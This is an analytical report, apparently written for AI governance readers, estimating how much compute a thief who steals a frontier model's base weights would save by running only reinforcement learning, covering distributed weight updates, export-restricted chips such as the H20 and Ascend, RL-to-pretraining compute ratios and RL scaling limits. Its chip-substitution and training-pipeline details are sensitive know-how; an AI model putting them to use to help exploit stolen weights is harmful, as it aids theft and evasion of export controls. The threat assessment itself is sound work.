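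The main obstacle is delivering new weights after every step. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in one central cluster while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on a mixture of chips. Sending the volunteers 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. This hardly slowed the run, because the volunteers could generate rollouts with weights two steps old. At the same speed, sending the hypothetical model's 2 terabytes would take seven and a half hours.

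However, the trainers do not have to send all the weights. Each RL step changes the weights so slightly that most of the changes disappear when the trainers round their high-precision copy to the format the generators use. The trainers can send only the weights that still differ after rounding, and the generators can rebuild the new version exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this reduces the data about a hundredfold. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a 79-fold reduction with settings meant for ordinary internet connections. That reduction would shrink the invented model's update to 25 gigabytes, which would take less than six minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed.

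Cursor has done this with a model of about the same size. Its Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The production run used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. After each step, the training machines uploaded the compressed weight changes, a handful of gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage. Fireworks AI's generating clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, so they didn't need a direct connection to the training machines.

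A developer with enough chips in one place gains little by spreading them out. Prime Intellect ran the RL for INTELLECT-3, its later and larger model, in a single cluster with fast links. Spreading the work out would appeal to a thief because several modest clusters can together do most of what a large one can.

INTELLECT-2 was trained from QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive RL. QwQ-32B was less stable to train than another model built on the same base, and the team suspects that each further round of RL makes a model harder to train stably. INTELLECT-2 scored at most about two points higher than QwQ-32B on math and coding tests. Anyone who starts from a finished model could face the same instability. A thief might have to repeat parts of a run after training collapsed, which would increase the compute needed.

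### What has to stay together

Updating the weights still takes a tightly linked cluster. Full training of the invented model needs at least 200 H100s just to have enough memory, and at every step the chips must combine their results before any can continue. In *SLAI T-Rex*'s first profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time, even inside a system with fast internal links.

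According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips is enough to support about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second in that model's expert layers without slowing the arithmetic. At that ratio, an H100 running at its 16-bit peak needs about 160 gigabytes per second. INTELLECT-2's average internet speed was 0.07 gigabytes per second. A generator that spreads one copy of the model over several chips also needs fast links, but only among those chips.

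In the example run, only the 2,500 trainers would need to be tightly linked. With Alibaba's ratio of one to five, that number would fall to about 1,700 of the 10,000 chips. Either would be a large cluster for a thief with restricted access to chips, but pre-training on 10,000 chips would normally require all of them to be in one place.

### How well restricted chips do each job

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States restricted the H800. It has 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed but 19 percent more memory bandwidth and 20 percent more memory, so it should be good at generation and bad at training.

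*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for math problems, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each dollar of rent, H20s generated 2.72 times as many tokens as H800s, while H800s trained on 3.12 times as many tokens as H20s. A thief short of chips would care more about the output of each chip than about rent. An H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent as an H20, which means each H20 generated tokens about 95 percent as fast as an H800 but trained only a ninth as fast.

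The H20's advantage shrinks, and can disappear, in tasks with many turns. Each time the environment returns a result, the model must process it before writing the next action, and processing many tokens at once depends on arithmetic speed. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total to rent. On math rollouts with few turns, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s.

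The table shows how many H20s would replace the H100s in the example run, according to each set of results. It treats the H800 as equal to the H100 because the two have the same arithmetic and memory speeds.

| Job | H100s in the example | Speed of one H20 relative to one H800 | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating math rollouts (Yan and colleagues) | 7,500 | 95% | 7,900 |
| Generating math rollouts with few turns (Gao and colleagues) | 7,500 | 42–68% | 11,000–18,000 |
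| Generating rollouts in a game with many turns (Gao and colleagues) | 7,500 | As low as 18% | Up to 42,000 |
| Updating the weights (Yan and colleagues) | 2,500 | 11% | 22,000 |

These numbers come from small models, so they are only a rough guide to a trillion-parameter model. The H20's larger memory and faster links within a server would probably help it more with a model that has to span several chips. Even so, Patel and AJ's statement that the H20 is better than the H100 at running models is true only for some kinds of task. Fixing bugs in real software typically takes 30 to 50 turns, so coding agents are among the models that H20s are least suited to train.

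A thief with both H800s and H20s could divide the work between them. With the trainers fixed on 32 H800s, Gao and colleagues compared three sets of generators that cost about the same. A mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with each task sent to the more suitable chip, completed steps 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s. The two kinds of chip don't have to be in the same place. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation for a 7-billion-parameter model to a separate cluster of H20s and left the trainers on H800s. For the same hardware cost, the run processed 23 to 31 percent more than it had in a single data centre.

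Older chips also suit generation better than training. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but 60 percent of its memory bandwidth. INTELLECT-2's design allows generation even on consumer graphics cards, but each copy of a trillion-parameter model would need many of them.

Huawei's Ascend chips can handle the training side with enough engineering. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 percent utilisation when Huawei trained a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of them. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that rewriting the software raised utilisation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 12 to 34 percent on the newer Ascend 910C. Both 30 and 34 percent are in the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on Nvidia chips. But neither run was RL, in which rollouts of very different lengths make it harder to divide the work evenly.

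*MindSpeed RL* (2025) describes a full RL loop on Chinese hardware. The team trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 384 Ascend chips, and the model's scores rose steadily. The responses were only about 2,000 tokens long, compared with up to 65,536 in INTELLECT-3, so the run put much less strain on memory. For generation with larger models, DeepSeek has tested a method of overlapping communication and arithmetic on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports speedups of up to 1.96 times for work such as RL rollouts.

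Mixing chips from different makers also creates numerical mismatches. Training relies on calculating how likely each token was when the generator produced it, but different chips and software round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny discrepancy can send a token to a different expert and greatly change its probability. Senghaas and colleagues warn that such mismatches can crash a run several days in. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the pass rate their runs were approaching from 52 to 61 percent.

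Developers have found ways to limit the problem. Composer 2's generators recorded which experts they had used for each token, and the trainers used the same experts. INTELLECT-2's trainers recalculated every token's probability instead of relying on figures from the volunteers' chips. A thief could copy both methods but would have to make them work on its own mix of hardware before starting a long run.

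## The growing share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning

Someone who steals a model avoids the pre-training but still has to do the reinforcement learning (RL) needed to improve it further. How much compute the theft saves depends on r, the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, r was about 0.002. By the middle of 2025, one American developer may have raised it close to 1.

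### DeepSeek's early figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context window, and only 5,000 for post-training. During post-training, V3 also learned from the reasoning of an early R1-series model. The 5,000 hours cannot include the RL used to train that model, which would have taken far more GPU-hours.

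DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model and released it in January 2025. A first version, R1-Zero, learned by RL without any worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or roughly 100,000 H800-hours, 3.75 percent of V3's pre-training. R1 then took about 80 more hours on the same number of chips, plus 5,000 H800-hours to create examples for supervised fine-tuning. The total is about 147,000 H800-hours, or 5.5 percent of V3's pre-training.

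Outside estimates were much higher before DeepSeek disclosed these hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that the RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute for V3's pre-training, and cost about $1 million. At $2 an hour, the disclosed total comes to $294,000.

Some of the confusion arises because r is smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours, since RL uses chips less efficiently. If utilisation was 5 to 20 percent, as Denain and Wu assume, R1-Zero's run used 0.6 to 2.4 percent as many FLOP as V3's pre-training. Chip-hours are the better measure for a thief who is short of chips.

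The ratio of RL to pre-training compute also depends on how much compute the base model took. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on the RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for R1. But Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts this at under 1 percent of pre-training compute, because Nvidia started from a Meta model that had taken more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the same article estimates less than 0.01 percent. Before RL, Nvidia's model had learned from reasoning examples written by R1, and Microsoft's from examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A low ratio can therefore mean that another developer had already done much of the RL.

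### Two forecasts from 2025

A week after R1's release, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described RL for reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as a new kind of scaling that was still at its cheapest stage. He wrote that every company was spending little on it, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's $294,000 falls within that range.

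Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. A stolen base model would have met that condition. He expected this period to end quickly, because companies were trying to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Amodei had a stake in the argument, since he was calling for tighter controls on chips for competitors in China.

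In May 2025, Epoch AI tried to work out how long the rapid growth could last. Its best evidence was a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, which showed that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. The chart did not show which kind of training compute it counted, but Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25 percent on a difficult maths exam with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little compute in total would probably have done very badly on the exam.

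RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months once it made up a large part of the total. Epoch AI expected it to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, then slow to the growth rate of overall training compute, roughly fourfold a year. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170 times the 6 × 10²³ FLOP estimated for R1's RL, a gap that would close in seven to eleven months if RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months. R1's RL actually used several times less compute than estimated, but at that pace the error adds only a few months.

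According to the article, growth might stop sooner if developers run out of sufficiently difficult and varied problems, or if skills learned from maths and code don't carry over to tasks that are harder to grade.

### How the forecasts turned out

At xAI, RL compute may have caught up with pre-training sooner than Epoch AI expected. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong contributor estimated from outside the companies that RL had almost reached the scale of pre-training for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Grok 4's RL used nearly as much compute as its predecessor Grok 3, it used around 10²⁶ FLOP, since The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts Grok 3 above that figure. By Epoch AI's conversion, that much compute costs a few hundred million dollars, so Amodei's forecast of spending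 at that level would have come true within six months.

DeepSeek scaled up reinforcement learning much more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, puts the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost. If that refers to V3's pre-training, the budget was at least 266,000 H800-hours, or 1.8 times the total for R1 eleven months earlier. The increase could be larger, because DeepSeek gave only a lower bound, but it was probably far less than tenfold every few months.

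The table gives the ratios in the order the developers released the models, and separates disclosed figures from estimates.

| Model | RL or post-training as a share of pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Disclosed chip-hours, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Disclosed chip-hours, RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% | Disclosed chip-hours, including R1-Zero and example data |
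| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Disclosed RL hours, converted to FLOP by Epoch AI |
| o3 | Unknown, but ten times o1's RL compute | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI interprets it |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | Close to 100% | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Disclosed budget, all post-training |

Amodei's other prediction, that low spending on RL would soon stop being enough, is harder to judge. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, and that a variant with more RL on reasoning reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results suggest that almost a year after Amodei wrote, a developer could still produce a strong model while spending far less on RL than on pre-training. But DeepSeek also said that the gap between open models and the best proprietary ones was widening on complex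 tasks, partly because open developers used too little compute for post-training.

Published ratios remain rare, and they do not all count the same things. The post-training of V3.2 included training separate models for six specialities, each with a large amount of RL, and then using their outputs as training examples for the final model. Post-training for the fully open model *Olmo 3* (2025) took about nine days. Its developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, and pre-training still took most of the chip-hours. Counting these repeated runs gives a higher ratio than counting only the run that produced the released model. Wilhelm (2026) argues in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that RL papers should report total FLOP and how much went to generating rollouts, updating weights and grading. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether two developers' RL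 budgets are comparable.

### Pre-training speeds up again

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its pre-training progress going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports each base model's log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss, on OpenAI code that was kept out of the model's training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Lower values mean better predictions.

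GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 40 percent. A recent model that began to produce major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Most of that improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

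The flat part of the curve helps to explain why RL became so important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Much of the difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3 came from RL. The two models had about the same pre-training loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

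The steep part of the curve has more than one possible explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research and use computing capacity it already had. If so, part of the acceleration is a catch-up that OpenAI cannot repeat. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited, and its models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way.

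This evidence doesn't settle whether r is still rising. If OpenAI lowered its loss by using more compute for pre-training, r may have fallen. If it did so through more efficient methods, pre-training compute may not have increased, and r may have kept rising. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate the two explanations. Efficiency seems to matter a great deal at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

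Studies disagree on the best way to divide a training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared many splits for small models. It found that more pre-training was the better use of a small budget, but the best share for RL grew with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analysed a simplified network mathematically. In that network, the best share for RL first rose with the budget and then fell, and pre-training got the largest share. Neither study is close enough to a frontier model to fix a value of r, but the second shows that a larger budget does not always call for a larger share for RL.

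Hardware could also push the ratio either way. The LessWrong contributor notes that Nvidia's newer 72-chip servers improve efficiency more for RL than for pre-training. This would lower r in chip-hours if developers kept the number of rollouts the same, but they might use the gain to generate more. For frontier models in late 2026, an r of 0.3 to 3 seems plausible, but this is a guess based on scattered evidence.

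### What the theft saves

Suppose pre-training costs P and the next model's RL costs r × P. A developer starting from nothing pays P + rP for the final training run. A thief who uses the stolen base pays only rP. The fraction saved is therefore:

P / (P + rP) = 1 / (1 + r)

The table applies this to the invented model, whose pre-training takes 12 million H100-hours.

| r | Fraction saved | RL left to pay for, in H100-hours | Time on 1,000 H100s |
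|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 (R1-Zero) | 96% | 450,000 | 19 days |
| 0.1 (lower bound for V3.2) | 91% | 1.2 million | 50 days |
| 1 (rough estimate for Grok 4) | 50% | 12 million | 16 months |
| 3 | 25% | 36 million | 4 years |

The theft saves the same 12 million H100-hours in every row, and the fraction saved falls only because the thief has more RL left to run. A thief with 1,000 chips could finish in under three weeks at R1-Zero's ratio, but at a ratio of 3 the run would take so long that the result would be obsolete. Cursor's Composer models, built lawfully on another developer's base model, suggest that further training on that scale is realistic.

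The thief's saving also depends heavily on whether compute is measured in FLOP or H100-hours. The RL run of 5 trillion tokens in the earlier example used a third as many FLOP as pre-training, so the thief saves 75 percent of the FLOP. But the run took about 11 million H100-hours at 10 percent utilisation, so the saving in H100-hours is 52 percent.

Both figures understate the benefit in one respect for a thief with restricted chips. Only the trainers, about a quarter of the chips in the example RL run, have to be tightly linked. The run therefore uses about 2.8 million H100-hours on tightly linked chips, compared with 12 million for pre-training. The theft saves 81 percent of the hours on tightly linked clusters, which are the hardest kind for the thief to get.

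The formula compares the thief with a developer that has no base model. The victim still has its own copy, so it also needs compute only for the RL when it reuses the base for its next model. Theft removes the thief's disadvantage in pre-training, but a thief with fewer chips than the victim still needs longer for the RL. A run of 12 million H100-hours takes five days on 100,000 H100s and 16 months on 1,000.

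### When the stolen model has already had RL

A finished model carries the effects of past RL, which the formula ignores. Let s be the cost of that past RL relative to pre-training, and let r now be the total RL that the next model needs, including the part already done. A thief who can build directly on the past RL pays only (r − s)P, so the fraction saved rises to:

(1 + s) / (1 + r)

If s is 1 and r is 3, the thief saves 50 percent instead of 25. This is the best case, because it assumes that further RL on the finished model works as well as it would in one continuous run. Jaghouar and colleagues encountered instability when they continued training QwQ-32B, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. DeepSeek trained all of V3.2's specialists from the same base checkpoint rather than from its previous finished model.

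Past RL can still help a thief who restarts from the base. The thief can have the finished model write solutions, remove the wrong ones with a grader, and fine-tune the base on the rest. DeepSeek used this method to make about 600,000 of R1's 800,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, which averaged about 5,400 tokens. Creating the examples took 5,000 H800-hours, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's RL had taken. In V3.2, models trained on the specialists' examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and more RL effectively eliminated the difference. So the thief may be able to recover most of s with a small part of the compute originally spent on it, even if continuing directly from the finished model fails.

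### When the victim builds a new base

The savings formula assumes that the old base is good enough for the next model, which was reasonable during the flat period in OpenAI's record. Someone who stole GPT-4o's base in 2024 would have had about the same loss as o3's base, and would mainly have needed to do the RL. Someone who stole GPT-5.2's base at the end of 2025 would have been in a much worse position a year later, because GPT-6.2 is built on a far better base.

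At the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated, a base that was current in February 2026 would be about 0.12 behind by November. Falling that far behind would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The thief could still save 96 percent of the cost of a model by reusing the old base, but that model might not match the victim's next release. To match the new base, the thief would have to do its own pre-training, and the theft would save none of that cost unless the stolen model could help make pre-training cheaper.

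Between these extremes, a developer can update an old base with continued pre-training. DeepSeek did this for V3.2, training an existing checkpoint on about 944 billion more tokens to introduce a more efficient way of handling long texts. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take 170,000 H800-hours, or 6 percent of the original pre-training time. If c is the compute for such an update relative to pre-training, the thief saves a fraction 1/(1 + c + r) of the total compute, which is 86 percent when c is 0.06 and r is 0.1. But DeepSeek aimed to cut running costs without losing quality, and V3.2's first version performed about as well as its predecessor, so this example does not show that a thief could close a gap in pre-training loss with as little compute.

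How quickly stolen base models go out of date in future may depend partly on agreements between developers. Pachocki proposes common limits on measures such as pre-training loss, which companies would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of RL instead. The limit would also keep a stolen base model near it current for longer, but the thief would need more RL to keep up.

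## How far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model

The savings formula assumes that, with enough compute, reinforcement learning (RL) on a stolen base model can match the victim's next model. But improvement might level off however much compute the thief adds, or RL might only make the model more consistent at tasks it can already do some of the time. In either case, even a thief with plenty of chips would eventually need a better base model.

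### The RL scaling curve

The best public data on how RL levels off come from Khatri and colleagues, whose study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, which have about two and a half times the H100's peak speed. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

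R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest stage, closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling on the pass rate at 64.5 percent. A power law fitted to the same data, the usual choice for pre-training, wrongly predicted that the pass rate would approach 100 percent. According to the S-curve, the model had made 93 percent of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent after 100,000, and would have reached about 99 percent after 200,000.

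The table compares this run with three others. The last column follows from the fitted curves.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 61% | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| 8B model, rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| 8B model, larger batches (the 100,000-hour run) | 64.5% | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 71% | 4,200 | 16,000 |

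Longer rollouts raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but approaching it took much more compute. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the run with long rollouts had made only about a third of its gain, while the standard run had made 90 percent of its own. A thief with few chips might therefore do better with settings with a lower ceiling.

These ceilings apply to one model trained repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems. New and harder problems could allow further progress. The runs were also small by frontier standards. At peak speed, 100,000 GB200-hours equal about 250,000 H100-hours, or 2 percent of the example run on the invented model. No frontier developer appears to have published such a curve for its own models.

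### Why the recipe moves the ceiling

The ceiling also depends on details of the training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent in the first version of their recipe by using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer.

That layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, which magnifies small errors. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit training format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding can shift a score by up to 0.0625, enough to change a token's probability by about 6 percent. In 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values is about two millionths.

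The generators and trainers round differently, and the training program treats some of the resulting errors as real changes in the model, giving the affected tokens too much or too little influence. More compute repeats these errors instead of removing them, which is probably why they lowered the ceiling rather than just slowing the run.

Extra compute cannot make up for a low ceiling. If the 8-billion-parameter model had started at a pass rate of 25 percent, the final recipe, ScaleRL, would have exceeded 52 percent after about 4,500 GPU-hours, a level the version with the rounding problem would never have reached.

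The choice of loss function (the formula that turns scores into weight changes) also changed the ceiling, as did the limit on probability ratios in one common method. Other choices mainly changed how fast the model learned. But the effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the larger Scout model did worse.

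A thief who lacked the victim's RL recipe and used a poor one might see progress stop and conclude that the stolen model had reached its limit. Published recipes such as ScaleRL reduce this risk, and short test runs can show early on that a recipe will level off at low performance. Khatri and colleagues used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each early comparison, and found that the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a stable run predicted the next 8,000 well. Together, though, such tests use a lot of compute. About three-quarters of the study's compute went to runs other than the largest.

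A thief may have more trouble finding enough tasks, but it can reuse the ones it has. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems. Repeating a small set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using the same total number of different problems. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, learning those particular problems at the expense of its performance on new ones.

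### The case that RL only sharpens

A rising pass rate does not reveal whether a model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable on old ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

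pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256 is 99.4 percent. Now suppose RL produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. It scores 60 percent at any k, so it does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem but worse with 256.

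Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on math, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered pass@256.

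A base model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right answer. The team checked the reasoning by hand on 25 hard school-level math problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a set of tests. The team's claim that the RL-trained model's reasoning was already typical of the base model has less support. It relies on the probabilities the base model gave to the RL-trained model's answers, which the team measured on only two problems.

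Later studies found much the same. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 problems after RL that it had got wrong before, but the base model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often after finishing. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and math sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained models solved, just five (3.5 percent) held up under further checks.

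### The case that RL adds abilities

Yue and colleagues acknowledged that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many turns might produce different results. In one early response, Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the project reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

But ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) got the same model improving again by generating 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. The model can only learn from correct solutions that appear, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If each rollout has a 1 percent chance of being correct, a group of 16 has a 15 percent chance of containing a correct solution, while a group of 512 has a 99 percent chance. But the gains were small. After 174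 hours on 64 H100s, the math score had risen from 61.7 to 63.0 and the code score from 52.0 to 54.2. These are first-attempt scores, so they don't show that the model could solve anything new.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) gives clearer evidence because its experiments controlled exactly what the model saw in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL never raised pass@128 on problems in that range. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost zero. RL therefore added ability when the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model to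 solve reliably. Yue and colleagues mostly tested math and coding, which pre-training already covers heavily.

A model that can do each step of a task may still not learn through RL to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which a model that had learned two functions separately learned through RL to apply one to the other's output. *Select and Improve* (2026) did not reproduce this in a different setting, where RL extended a model's ability to chain steps only if fine-tuning had already included some two-step examples. A possible explanation comes from Qu's own experiments, in which models that could do every step failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for RL to start improving them. Fine-tuning on such examples takes little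 compute, so a thief could use them to bring harder tasks within reach of RL.

RL can also add some abilities while removing others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models learned to solve problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but they lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so overall pass@256 fell. Changing the order of the problems may limit the losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RL slightly lowered average pass@256, while choosing problems to suit the model's current limits let it solve some previously unsolved ones. Some of these gains may be luck, since a base model that fails 256 times might succeed on the next attempt.

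Tasks with many turns have received less study. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open Chinese model, to search for information. After three rounds of RL, the trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. That is a large gain, but base models in Yue and colleagues' tests usually needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up. Cursor also reported that RL raised both Composer 2's average result and its best result over several attempts.

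On balance, RL seems mainly to make a model reliable at tasks it can already do occasionally, and to add new abilities close to those it already has. A thief could extend the model's abilities further by repeating the process with harder tasks, but no public study establishes how many rounds would work. Almost all the evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models.

Improving reliability alone could still make a model much more useful. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the RL-trained models' pass@1 for all six RL algorithms tested. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds in 90 percent of attempts. RL could therefore seem to have given a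 model a new ability when it had only made the model more consistent.

How much RL improves a stolen model may depend on which version the thief has. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level math. When the team fine-tuned the same checkpoint first, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@32. This gives a thief another reason to want the base model as well as the finished one.

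### Ord on the inefficiency of RL

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord questions how much a model can learn from RL for the compute it uses. He compares the information available to a model in pre-training and in RL. In pre-training, each token supplies at most 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. In RL, a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per rollout, and only when the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If the model succeeds 15 times out of 16, each score supplies about a third of a bit.

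With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the hardest tasks for OpenAI's o3 took about a million tokens each, which would reduce that figure another hundredfold. He concludes that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same compute.

By the same calculation, the invented model's 20 trillion pre-training tokens supply about 60 trillion bits, at 3 bits each. The example RL run has 100 million rollouts, so it supplies at most 100 million bits. Pre-training therefore supplies at least about 600,000 times as many bits, although the two runs use almost the same number of H100-hours.

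Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are much more useful than others. Many of the bits learned in pre-training record details such as the exact wording of a forum comment. A few bits can change a model's behaviour a lot if they select between methods it already knows, which fits the evidence that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities. Partial credit for incomplete solutions could also supply more than one bit per rollout.

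He suspects that the lack of information limits the range of skills RL teaches more than how well it teaches them. A model could become excellent at the tasks its developer chose without improving much elsewhere. Tan and colleagues' results support this. RL on math problems improved their models on other math tests, but it barely helped with code or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A thief would therefore need tasks in many fields to match the victim's whole next release.

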